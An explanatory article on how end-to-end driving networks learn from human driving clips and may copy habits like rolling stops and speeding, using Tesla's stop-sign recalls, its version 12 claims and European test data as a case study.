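# Driving systems trained on human driving video, and the bad habits they may copy

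## How a car learns to drive from recordings of people

Several carmakers now sell cars that steer, brake and accelerate through city streets while the driver supervises. In a growing number of these cars, a single neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions) turns camera images into driving commands. Engineers call such a network an end-to-end driving policy. The best-known product of this kind is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which a human must watch at all times. To train the network, a company collects clips, which are short recordings of people's driving that include how each driver used the wheel and pedals. The company then adjusts the network until its commands resemble the drivers' actions.

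Many people roll past stop signs and exceed speed limits, and a network that learns to drive by copying them may pick up these habits too. But copying is only one possible cause when such a car breaks a traffic law. An engineer may have programmed the violation on purpose, or the person in the car may have asked for it. The system may also have misread a sign or learned to drive under another country's law. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

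### From written rules to one network

For decades most engineers built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. One module finds the cars, signs and lane markings in the sensor data, another works out where the car is, another plans a path, and a last one operates the steering and pedals. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stanley, the car that won a driverless race held by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Its software had around thirty modules in six layers. Engineers can write a traffic law into such a program as an instruction, such as "if there is a stop sign ahead, bring the speed to zero at the line, then check for traffic". They can read and change that instruction, and if the car makes a mistake, they can look for the module at fault.

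Written rules are weak because they must cover so many situations. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down, but on a highway braking sharply could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers must first decide that the software should detect balls, then write a different response for each kind of road. They would have to do the same for road works, accidents ahead and other drivers' mistakes.

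An end-to-end policy replaces the whole chain with one learning task. The network can use cues that no engineer thought to list, such as a hidden car's headlights reflecting off other objects at night. The drawback is that the software contains no stop-sign instruction for anyone to inspect. The car stops because drivers in the clips stopped in similar scenes. Tampuu and colleagues consider this the main difficulty of the approach, because with few intermediate outputs it is hard or even impossible to work out why the network drove as it did.

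In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network, learned to predict the steering angle from camera and radar images and kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads. The chip company NVIDIA revived the method in 2016 with a much larger network, but in 2020 Tampuu and colleagues still called the modular approach the conventional one in industry. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the industry's move away from that approach to 2024 and 2025. It dates Tesla's move to 2024, when version 12 of FSD replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The paper is favourable to Tesla, but the date matters for judging any particular violation, because a Tesla that broke a rule before version 12 was running much code that people had written.

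### What the training rewards

The standard method is imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning. Write *s* for the scene, meaning the camera images and whatever else the network receives, such as the car's current speed. Write *a* for the action that the recorded driver took, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the network gives to that action in that scene. Training adjusts the network to make this sum, taken over all the clips, as large as possible:

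Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to what the driver did. It heavily penalizes a probability near zero, because the score uses the logarithm of the probability. The speed limit enters the formula only as a sign in the image, and no term measures whether the driver's action was lawful, so a clip of a driver rolling past a stop sign counts as much as a clip of a driver who stops.

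Suppose that on some road 60% of drivers go 5 mph over the limit and 40% drive at the limit, and that nothing in the scene distinguishes the two groups. If the network gives probability *q* to driving 5 mph over, its average score on this road is 0.6 log *q* + 0.4 log(1 − *q*). The score is highest, at −0.67 (in natural logarithms), when *q* = 0.6, the share of drivers who speed. A network that gave 99% probability to driving at the limit would score −2.77, so training would raise its *q* towards 0.6.

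How the car then behaves depends on how engineers turn the learned probabilities into one speed.

Some networks output a single number, and training minimises the squared distance between that number and what the driver did. This is equivalent to assuming that drivers' speeds scatter in a bell curve of fixed width around the output. On the example road, the excess speed *v* that minimises 0.6(*v* − 5)² + 0.4*v*² is 3, so the car always drives 3 mph over the limit, a speed that none of the recorded drivers chose. At a stop sign, if even a few recorded drivers roll through, the average speed is above zero, so a network trained this way never quite stops.

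Other systems pick an action at random according to the learned probabilities. The car then goes 5 mph over the limit on 60% of its drives and keeps to the limit on the rest, speeding as often as the people it learned from. A third option is to always take the most likely action. The car then goes 5 mph over on every drive, even though only 60% of the drivers did. This method can also erase a habit. If only 40% of the drivers had been speeding, the most likely action would have been to keep to the limit, and the car would never speed.

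Unlike in the example, a real road scene usually carries some information about how people will drive, such as the speed of the surrounding traffic or the hour of the day, and the network learns a separate split for each kind of scene. Engineers also seldom give every clip equal weight. If they counted each lawful clip twice, the split on the example road would become 57% lawful to 43% speeding, and a car that takes the likeliest action would switch from always speeding to never speeding. Choosing, grading and weighting clips is called curation, and it gives a company considerable control over which habits the car copies.

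Nebot and Berrio Perez also conclude that imitation learning tends to reproduce "human-style biases", because it optimises similarity to human driving. They describe imitation learning as the first of two training stages. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network improves by trial and error using a score for good outcomes, which can include obeying the law.

### Where copying goes wrong

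Imitation can also produce violations that no recorded driver committed, partly because small errors accumulate. The clips show only situations that the human drivers got into, and the network's errors can take the car into others. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of drivers who always keep near the centre of the road. Their clips never show a car steering back from the edge, so a network that drifts slightly to one side has nothing to copy and may drift further. Researchers call this mismatch between training scenes and driving scenes distribution shift.

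Even a low error rate matters because the network acts so often. Nebot and Berrio Perez put Tesla's system at 36 cycles a second, or 21,600 in a ten-minute drive. At a hypothetical rate of one error in 10,000 cycles, the car would make about two errors in that time, and each would change the images the network receives next. A car that approaches a stop sign slightly faster than any recorded driver did has no example to copy, and if it overshoots the line, it did not learn that mistake from a recorded driver.

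Engineers can teach the car to recover from mistakes in several ways. They can shift and rotate the camera images so the car appears to have left the centre of the lane, and pair each altered image with the steering that would bring it back. They can add noise to the steering while a person drives, which forces the driver to demonstrate a recovery, though Tampuu and colleagues think this may be too dangerous outside simulation. In a third method, DAgger, the network does some of the driving, and an expert supplies the right action for the situations the network gets into.

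Drivers who take over from a supervised system provide something like DAgger's corrections, and according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla used such interventions as a training signal for version 12. Training on these takeovers may reintroduce human habits. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, quotes a participant who often took over at busy intersections because the car hesitated too long. If a company treats every takeover as the correction of a mistake, impatient drivers will teach the network to go sooner. The effect therefore depends on which takeovers the company uses for training.

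Causal confusion is a different kind of failure, in which a network relies on details of the scene that predict the driver's action but are not the reason for it. It can happen because the training objective favors any detail that helps predict the action. In a queue at a red light, for example, the brake lights of the car in front predict that the driver will stop almost as well as the red signal does. A network that relied on the brake lights would match the driver's action in most of those clips but fail when it was first in line. Tampuu and colleagues consider imitation learning for driving particularly prone to this because camera images contain many accidental correlations.

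More data does not necessarily help. Most recorded driving is straight and at a steady speed, so a network trained to match it as closely as possible on average may become slightly more accurate in common situations but less accurate in rare, hard ones. Tampuu and colleagues cite work in which training on more data made a network generalise worse. They also cite a team that gave extra weight to rare steering angles and speeds, which improved the results enough that the team did not need further artificial images.

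### How often people break the rules

Whether a car that copies human drivers obeys the law therefore depends on how common each habit is, and in which scenes. Speeding, for example, is much more common on some British roads than on others. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (Department for Transport, 2025) uses data from 78 automatic traffic counters on stretches of road with no junctions, sharp bends, hills or speed cameras nearby. In 2024, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did so on motorways, but only 9% did so on single carriageways with the 60 mph national limit. Only 4% of cars on 30 mph roads and 7% on motorways exceeded the limit by more than 10 mph. Speeding has become less common on both of these types of road since 2018, when about half of cars exceeded the limit.

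The methods in the 60/40 example would produce cars that drive quite differently on these roads. Free-flowing cars on British motorways averaged 68 mph, under the 70 mph limit, so a network that learned the average would drive legally there. One that picked its speed at random from the speeds people drove would break the limit about as often as they do. On 30 mph roads, 42% of cars were speeding by day and 56% by night. If a network chose only between speeding and not speeding, and always made the more common choice, it would obey the limit by day and break it at night. These figures are for free-flowing traffic, and the Department for Transport expects speeding to be less common across all roads.

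Recent figures on speeding in the United States come from surveys. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, surveyed 2,699 licensed drivers in July and August 2025 (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*). In the previous 30 days, 48% said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway at least once, and 37% said they had driven 10 mph over on a residential street. These figures count a driver who did it once the same as one who does it daily, and only about 13% said they drove 15 mph over on freeways regularly or fairly often. Drivers may also understate how much they speed. The survey establishes that serious speeding is widespread among American drivers, but it doesn't measure the share of cars over the limit at a given moment, which is what a network would learn from.

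A second survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), covered more than 16,000 American drivers and included focus groups. Some 49% of those surveyed agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the speed limit, and many in the focus groups regarded about 10 mph over as acceptable. If drivers do match the speed of the cars around them, a network that does the same is copying them accurately, and the posted limit will have little influence on it. Insurance Journal's *Despite Risk, Speeding Becoming Normalized AAA Study Finds* (2026) cites a figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that speeding was a factor in nearly 30% of traffic deaths in 2024.

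In *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) put cameras in the cars of 32 drivers from the Omaha area in Nebraska for four weeks each. A reviewer then classified 3,004 passages through stop-sign intersections in Nebraska and Iowa. Drivers made a full stop, which the researchers defined as at least two seconds at rest, in 1,140 of them (38%). In most of the others the driver made a rolling stop, slowing down without coming to rest, and in the remainder the driver did not slow down.

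Drivers made a full stop in 85% of passages where a crossing vehicle affected their approach, but in only 20% where no crossing vehicle was present. Of 1,660 passages in which a study participant was driving and neither traffic nor pedestrians interfered, 347 were full stops (21%), 1,036 were rolling stops (62%) and 277 involved no slowing (17%). A network that took the most likely action in these clips would stop for crossing cars and roll through every empty intersection. It might also learn to treat the crossing car, rather than the sign, as the reason to stop.

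The sample is small, and 18 of the 32 drivers had type 1 diabetes, the subject of the research. The two-second threshold is also strict, and a looser definition could give a higher rate of full stops. A driver who stopped for one second fits none of the three categories. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given a much lower estimate of the share of people who stop fully.

A camera study in Colorado found better behaviour. For the *Driver Behavior Study*, the cycling organisation Bicycle Colorado and the traffic-camera company Obvio filmed 196 sites for 30 minutes each, including 37 with stop signs. According to Obvio's *New Study Finds Nearly 7,900 Traffic Violations In 30-Minute Windows* (2026), 44.5% of vehicles did not stop properly at the stop signs, while the violation rate at red lights was 1.7%. The team chose places where residents had raised safety concerns, which may have inflated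 the rates. Both partners also campaign for automated enforcement, which is Obvio's business. Drivers' own impressions are similar, as 47% of the drivers in Zhang and Steinbach's survey thought that others in their neighbourhood always or almost always came to a complete stop.

The recordings that researchers use to train and test driving networks contain the same sort of behaviour. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how well drivers in a public dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company, kept a safe distance from the car ahead. Over 14 million data points, just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the rest departed from it only slightly. Some of the worst apparent breaches were detection errors in which two vehicles overlapped, so violations counted by software can include measurement errors as well as bad driving.

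### Five origins of a violation

These figures give a baseline for assessing a car's behaviour. A violation by a self-driving car can have five causes, and each should leave its own kind of evidence.

A *copied habit* is rule-breaking that the network learned because the recorded drivers did it. The best sign of one is that the car breaks the rule about as often as people do and in the same circumstances, for example by rolling through stop signs at empty intersections but stopping fully for crossing traffic. Drivers in Colorado run red lights less often than they roll past stop signs. A car that rolls past stop signs may well be copying people, but running red lights is rare enough among drivers that a car that did it often would need another explanation. Still, such a resemblance is only circumstantial evidence. A proper test would train one network on all the clips and another on only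 the lawful ones, then compare how they drive. A company can do that with its own recordings, but outsiders have only public data.

Engineers may also have programmed the violation on purpose, which makes it a *written-in allowance*. An allowance should be documented in a specification, a release note or correspondence with a regulator. The behaviour should start and end at exact thresholds, for instance below a certain speed and only when no other car is in view, and one software update should remove it everywhere at once. Participants in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* recalled that FSD Beta, an earlier test version of Tesla's system, used to roll through stop signs but always came to a full stop after NHTSA stepped in. One participant complained that rolling was "a natural normal thing to do" in some places. An allowance can have much the same effect as a copied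 habit, since engineers may write one to match what people do.

Rule-breaking that the person in the car selects is a *driver setting*. The usual example is the speed offset, the percentage above the detected limit that a driver lets the system reach. The car's log should show whether speeding comes from this setting, because the excess speed would follow the chosen value and disappear when the driver sets it to zero. Responsibility is harder to assign, because a company decided to offer the setting. If the setting also selects between driving styles that the network learned from different clips, the drivers in those clips have contributed too.

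A *recognition error* occurs when the system misreads a light, a sign or a lane. The screen in the car may show the wrong speed limit, or the fault may recur only at one half-hidden sign or in low sun. The direction of the mistake also helps identify the cause, since misreading a sign can make a car too slow as easily as too fast. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that FSD sometimes keeps to a lower posted limit at hours when that limit does not apply, which it probably did not learn from drivers in a hurry. Causal confusion can look much the same from outside, but a car that relies on the wrong cue may run a light that its cameras saw clearly.

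The last origin is a *law mismatch*, in which the system learned under different traffic rules from those where it now drives. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, while many European countries forbid it unless a sign or signal permits the turn. A network trained on American clips could make that turn illegally in one of those countries even though every driver it learned from obeyed the law. Evidence of a law mismatch is a violation that appears when the system enters a new country and that would have been legal where the company recorded its clips. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect that systems will need to adapt to local rules, signs and driving culture at every launch in a new country.

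One car can combine several of these approaches. As Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, NVIDIA's design runs an end-to-end policy alongside a conventional rule-based system, and a monitor hands control to the rule-based system when confidence in the policy drops. If such a car committed a violation, an investigator would first have to check the logs to see which system was driving.

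## Tesla and the stop sign, 2020 to 2026

Teslas have rolled through stop signs for at least two reasons. From October 2020 until early 2022, some did so because Tesla's engineers had programmed a function to do this. Later, version 12 of FSD copied recorded drivers, who mostly roll through stop signs at empty intersections, so Tesla had to train the car not to roll through them.

### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

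On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent a software release to the small group of customers who were trying out FSD Beta. The release introduced a function that Tesla called "rolling stop". It worked at all-way stops, which are intersections where every approach has a stop sign, and it let the car drive through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph without first coming to rest. Tesla explained the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that the manufacturer fills in. The car rolled through only under seven conditions:

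1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. Its speed was below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. The car had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

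If any one of these failed, the car made a complete stop.

Tesla's engineers plainly wrote this allowance into the software. The behaviour had exact limits, it started with one dated release, and Tesla could list its conditions in full. The 5.6 mph figure also suggests deliberate programming, because it equals 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h, which is probably the round number in the code.

Tesla's allowance still resembled what people do. The drivers Barnwal and colleagues recorded mostly stopped for crossing vehicles and rolled through empty intersections, and Tesla allowed rolling stops under nearly the same conditions. Its rules were stricter than the habits of some of those drivers, who did not slow down at all.

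The rolling stop was written into the software, but it also depended on a driver setting. According to Motor Authority, the function required the driver to select "Assertive", one of three driving profiles along with "Chill" and "Average". Tesla nevertheless reported that 100% of the 53,822 recalled cars had the defect, which would include cars whose owners had never turned the function on.

Two of the conditions depended on what the car's cameras detected. If they missed a cyclist, the software would treat the intersection as clear and the car would roll through, whereas a full stop would have given it a moment longer to detect the cyclist. People who roll through stop signs take the same risk, though they can sometimes make eye contact with the cyclist.

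Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and January 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and decided on January 20 to issue a recall. The company knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with it. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that there "were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. His figure is compatible with the filing, which gives 5.6 mph as the maximum, but that maximum is almost three times the speed he gave. Even at 2 mph, the car did not come to a full stop. Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* notes that the rolling stop, which Americans often call a "California stop", is largely illegal even in California.

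Tesla's remedy was a software update that it expected to start sending out in early February 2022. The update disabled the function without a workshop visit, and according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, later FSD Beta releases would not contain it either. Removing the behaviour was easy because it was a separate piece of software with its own switch.

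InsideEVs later reported that an FSD Beta tester got a ticket when his Model 3 rolled through a stop sign in front of a police patrol. He did not say which profile he had selected, and his account alone cannot establish whether the recalled function, another part of the software or he himself was at fault.

### The recall of February 2023

On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had potential concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked the company to file a recall notice. Tesla decided to do so on February 7, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, 2023). This recall covered 362,758 vehicles, nearly seven times as many as the first, because Tesla had opened the test version to many more customers. Fortune (2023) described it as part of a larger investigation of Tesla's automated driving systems.

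The four situations were yellow lights, stop signs, changes of speed limit and turn-only lanes. On stop signs, NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023) says the system might enter an intersection "without coming to a complete stop". Tesla's filing instead refers to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when no other road users are at the intersection. Tesla's wording implies that the car did stop, but so briefly that an observer might not notice.

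Both descriptions may be right about different passes through stop signs, and much depends on the definition of a stop. A car that stopped for a fifth of a second would satisfy a literal reading of the law but fail the two-second test that Barnwal and colleagues used. Either way, the problem was worst at empty intersections, where people also stop least.

Tesla explained the cause of the behaviour in detail in 2022 but gave no cause in its 2023 filing, so the origin is harder to establish in the later case. Hand-written code still governed how the car drove at that time, so the car had not simply learned the behaviour from video clips. Tesla could have allowed it deliberately, a braking routine could have let the car creep, or the stops could have met the engineers' target but looked too short to everyone else.

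The description of the fix favours the braking routine as the explanation, but it is not conclusive. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the company improved the car's "slowdown control profile", or how it slows on the approach, to make the manoeuvre feel "more perceptible and natural". The notes give no minimum time at rest and no speed that the car must reach. An update that fits this description could make the stop more obvious to passengers without ensuring that the car stopped completely.

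On speed, NHTSA said the system might respond insufficiently when the posted limit changed, or might not adequately account for the driver having set the car to exceed the limit. Tesla attributed the behaviour to the signs the car detected and to the speed offset, which the driver sets. An insufficient response to a changed limit could be a recognition error or late braking.

Tesla changed three things. The car would begin slowing earlier for a speed limit sign it had detected. The speed limit icon on the screen would glow if the driver's chosen speed was more than 50% above the detected limit. Drivers could still set the car to exceed the limit, but only by a percentage and no longer by a fixed number of miles per hour. This last change has the most effect on slow roads. With a fixed offset of 15 mph, a car that leaves a 65 mph road for a 25 mph street may go from 80 mph to 40 mph, which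 is 60% over the limit on a street where people may be walking. With an offset of 20%, it would go from 78 mph to 30 mph.

Tesla began sending out the fix in FSD Beta version 11.3.1 on March 6, 2023, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. The company had found 18 warranty claims that might be related to the four problems and knew of no injuries or deaths.

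### Version 12 and the 0.5% figure

While NHTSA was pressing for these changes, a team at Tesla was building software that would make such changes much harder. Walter Isaacson describes the work in *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of his 2023 biography of Musk. By early 2023 the network had processed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars, and human graders had picked out driving worthy of "a five-star Uber driver", as Musk put it.

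Musk tried the new software in Palo Alto in mid-April 2023, in a car that ran very little traditional code. He never touched the steering wheel in 25 minutes, but he pressed the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was too cautious, once because it was "too deferential" at a four-way stop. Musk had also set the team a target for the number of miles the cars drove between human interventions, which large screens in the office displayed in real time.

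That target is a poor fit for stop signs. Few supervising drivers will grab the wheel when the car rolls gently through an empty intersection, since they would do the same. Some will press the accelerator if it stops fully and waits. If Tesla counts an accelerator press as an intervention, lawful stops could lower a team's score while rolling stops leave it unchanged.

On August 25, 2023, Musk broadcast a 45-minute drive with version 12 on his social network, X. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* quotes him as saying that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign or to wait a set number of seconds, and that the car was "just doing what people do". Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that Musk put version 11's explicit control code at more than 300,000 lines and said version 12 contained basically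 none of it.

At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign, drove over the painted stop line and continued without stopping, even though Musk told his viewers that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The most natural explanation is that the network had copied drivers who roll through stop signs, and the extra training had not yet outweighed their example. But this was only one intersection, and other faults, such as a late response to the sign, could look the same on a blurry video.

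Musk's passenger on the drive was Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk said barely 5% of drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs, and that his companion corrected the figure to 0.5%. Kothari attributes the 0.5% to Elluswamy, citing data that Tesla had analysed.

The 0.5% figure rests on a remark in a live video, made by someone in a position to know. Neither account of the drive gives the number of stops Tesla examined, the roads they were on or the speed that counted as zero. Tesla surely has more recordings of stop signs than any academic team. But 0.5% is far below the 38% that Barnwal and colleagues found, or their 21% for passages without interference. It is even further below the roughly 55% in the Colorado camera study, whose organisers may have applied a looser standard.

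The definition of stopping cannot explain why Barnwal and colleagues found 38% rather than 0.5%, because theirs was stricter, requiring two seconds at rest instead of an instant at zero speed. Their 32 drivers knew they had cameras in their cars, which may have made them more careful, but hardly enough to account for the gap.

The two figures may also count different things. In Notebookcheck's version, 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. If every driver stopped fully at 38% of signs, with each stop independent of the last, the chance of a full stop at five signs in a row would be 0.38⁵, or 0.8%, and at six in a row 0.38⁶, or 0.3%. A company that counted only drivers who stopped fully at every one of five or six signs could therefore get about 0.5% from the same behaviour that Barnwal and colleagues recorded. Real drivers are more consistent than this, so it would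 take more signs to reach so low a figure. The distinction matters for Tesla because the training depends on the share of clips with a full stop, not the share of drivers who always stop fully.

According to Teslarati, which drew on Isaacson's book, regulators were apparently still studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human actions that blur the traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. The article called the regulator the "National Highway Safety Board", probably a slip for NHTSA. By then NHTSA had in practice answered the question for Tesla through two recalls, because it had objected to a rolling stop even under seven cautious conditions. The agency does not approve driving software before release and can act only afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla began a very limited release of version 12 to selected American customers in January 2024.

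### Teaching a network something people rarely do

If Tesla's figure describes clips, then a collection of 1,000 stop-sign clips contains 5 in which the driver fully stopped and 995 in which the driver did not. A network trained on all of them equally would give a full stop a probability of about 0.5%. Engineers can raise this by giving full stops more weight in training.

Let *w* be the weight on each full stop, with every other clip keeping a weight of 1. For full stops to make up 90% of the total weight, *w* must satisfy

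5*w* / (5*w* + 995) = 0.9

which gives *w* = 9 × 995 / 5 = 1,791. Each of the five clips must count about 1,791 times. In general, if a share *p* of the clips shows the wanted behaviour and the engineers want it to have a share *t* of the weight, then

*w* = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

The right-hand factor causes the difficulty, because it grows very fast as *p* approaches zero.

At a weight of 1,791, a single clip accounts for 18% of the network's training on stop signs. If one of the five drivers stopped because of a dog in the road, or stopped two car lengths short of the line, the network would learn that too. The five clips also show at most five places, so the network will learn to treat whatever their roads and weather have in common as a reason to stop.

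The effective sample size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 clips here, it is about 6. The table shows how the result changes if the observational study is a better guide to the clips than Tesla's figure.

| Share of full stops | Full stops in 1,000 clips | Weight each needs for a 90% share | Part of all training weight on one full stop | Equally weighted clips worth as much |
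|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Tesla's figure) | 5 | 1,791 | 18% | 6 |
| 21% (Barnwal and colleagues, no interference) | 210 | 34 | 0.43% | 258 |
| 38% (Barnwal and colleagues, all passages) | 380 | 15 | 0.24% | 466 |

In the last two rows, reweighting is an ordinary adjustment, and no single clip has much influence. Tesla's claim that the task is hard is therefore only as reliable as the 0.5% figure.

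A fleet as large as Tesla's helps only partly. At a rate of 0.5%, a million stop-sign clips would include 5,000 full stops, which is plenty of variety. Each would still need a weight of 1,791, and they would not be a representative sample of intersections. Too many would show a crossing vehicle, so the network could keep rolling through stop signs when there was none. Discarding the rolling stops instead of weighting the full stops would leave the same few thousand examples, with the same bias.

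The 90% target does not guarantee a stop either. A network that always takes the most likely action would stop, and would do so even if each full stop had a weight of only 200. A network that picks actions at random, according to their learned probabilities, would still roll through one sign in ten. If the rolling drivers crossed the line at 4 mph, a network that outputs the average would cross at 0.4 mph every time.

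The direct solution is to record more full stops. If every clip counts once, a company would need to add 8,950 recordings of full stops to the original 1,000 clips to bring the share of full stops to 90%. If it added only 895, each full stop would need a weight of about 10. Company drivers can make these recordings at empty intersections, where ordinary drivers supply the fewest full stops.

In Europe, Tesla's trained operators have driven nearly 2 million miles by hand to produce training data the company calls "Golden Manual", according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules. The dossier breaks this mileage down by country and road type, but does not show how many stop signs the operators passed.

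The same dossier says the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and that a good understanding of traffic rules is one of the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. That seems to conflict with what Musk said on his drive. If only 0.5% of people stop fully, the network would learn to make complete stops only if someone had chosen, weighted or staged the clips. The phrase "high quality" may be meant to cover this.

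The British company Wayve had already published an early use of weighting rare examples on real streets, in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The training set held about 27 hours of driving by eight people in a European city, most of it almost straight.

The team divided the clips into bins by steering angle, choosing the edges so that the number of clips in a bin times its width was the same for all bins. They then gave each bin a total weight proportional to its width and repeated the procedure for speed within each bin. As a simplified example, suppose steering runs from 0 (straight) to 1 (full lock), with 900 of 1,000 clips between 0 and 0.1 and the other 100 between 0.1 and 1. These bins are valid because 900 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.9 both equal 90. The first bin gets a tenth of the total weight and the second gets nine tenths, so each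 clip of near-straight driving counts about 0.11 times and each clip of a real turn counts 9 times, a ratio of 81.

Hawke and colleagues balanced their training data by what the car was doing, without regard to whether it was legal, which would not be enough at a stop sign. Balancing by speed gives more weight to moments when the car is stationary, but those include traffic jams and red lights. For Tesla's purpose, a person or program must first identify the clips that show a driver coming to rest at a stop sign. If the company chose the wrong clips, the same technique could give more weight to the habits it wants to keep out.

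The Wayve paper also shows how a car can fail after it has stopped. A network that receives the car's current speed as an input tends to learn to predict that the speed will stay the same, so the car cannot pull away from a standstill. The researchers had similar trouble with motion information from the camera images. They added random noise to that information about half the time during training, so the network had to rely on other cues as well. A company that gives great weight to clips of cars stopped at stop lines also needs clips of drivers setting off again, or its customers will have to press the accelerator, as Musk did.

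### Stop signs on Tesla's European test routes

By 2025 Tesla was gathering evidence for European regulators, some of it about stop signs. Between June 1 and November 27 of that year, its safety drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen with FSD engaged. Tesla chose routes with many difficult features and states that it had not trained the system on any of these routes. It counted each encounter with a feature such as a roundabout, a crosswalk or a stop sign as one test, for a total of over 230,000 tests.

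FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.94%. Of the 24 types of encounter in Tesla's results, only keeping out of bus lanes had a lower pass rate, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The pass rate was 97.5% at traffic lights, 98.9% at roundabouts and 99.7% at crosswalks. Tesla classed none of the 191 stop-sign failures as safety-critical.

A test counted as failed only if the safety driver intervened. The stated standard was strict, because Tesla described the task as performing a complete stop and told its drivers to take over whenever necessary to prevent a traffic violation. But the result depended on whether the driver noticed a violation and reacted in time to prevent it. A car that crosses the line at 2 mph completes the violation within a second or two, leaving the driver little to correct.

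In Musk's broadcast, for example, his car rolled over a stop line and he let it continue, although he intervened later when it nearly ran a red light. Tesmanian called the drive flawless apart from that one intervention. Tesla's safety drivers had training and instructions that Musk's audience did not, so they probably let fewer rolling stops pass, but how many is unknown.

The failures are equally hard to interpret. A driver might have taken over because the car was about to roll through the stop sign, or because it had missed the sign altogether, stopped in the wrong place or refused to set off. Only the first would suggest a copied habit, and Tesla does not break down the 191 failures by cause. The 92.94% figure therefore cannot be read as the share of signs at which the car stopped, or compared with the 38% for people in Nebraska and Iowa.

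The car also faced fewer different signs than the number of tests suggests. One group of Tesla's daytime results includes 97 tests each for a bridge, a highway entry and a highway exit, and 582 for stop signs, exactly six times as many. The car probably drove one route 97 times and met the same six stop signs on each drive. Similar arithmetic for the other groups with stop signs suggests four, nine and about two per drive, so the 2,707 tests may have covered only about twenty signs.

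The pass rates in those groups ran from 88.1% (513 of 582) to 98.6% (843 of 855). With so few signs, one difficult junction could account for much of the difference. A single sign that the car failed at on seven drives out of ten would account for nearly all of the 69 failures in the lowest-scoring group. Tesla gives a 95% confidence interval of 91.9% to 93.9% for the overall rate, but the calculation treats every test as independent. The uncertainty is considerably larger for stop signs elsewhere in Europe.

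A direct measurement would record the car's lowest speed in the last few metres before the line and how long the wheels stayed at rest. Tesla must be able to do this, since its claim about human drivers depends on knowing which of them stopped completely. The same analysis of cars with FSD engaged, separated into empty and busy intersections, would show how well the extra training had worked and give the regulator firmer evidence than a driver's judgment. In a letter to Tesla dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA announced an investigation that includes whether FSD detects traffic signs and responds to them appropriately, and asked the company for information.

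## How Tesla and Li Auto choose which drivers to copy

A company that trains a car on human driving can choose which drivers, and which moments of their driving, the car learns from. Tesla grades clips from its customers' cars and employs trained operators to drive by hand and record their driving. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has selected the driving of experienced owners. Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took nearly the opposite approach and trained a network on cars that happened to be near the recording vehicle.

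### Grading customers' clips

In a passage of his Musk biography quoted by the blogger Philip Greenspun, Walter Isaacson raised the worry that a network that learns from Tesla's customers might be no better than the average driver. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, replied that it would be better, because Tesla used people's driving only "when they handled a situation well". Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Tesla trained the network on the clips that matched Musk's idea of a five-star Uber driver.

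Tesla's team found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and became very good after about 1.5 million. Grading that many clips is practical. If a worker needs one minute per clip and rejects half of them, 1.5 million accepted clips take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. Tesla could also collect enough clips, since it had almost two million cars on the road.

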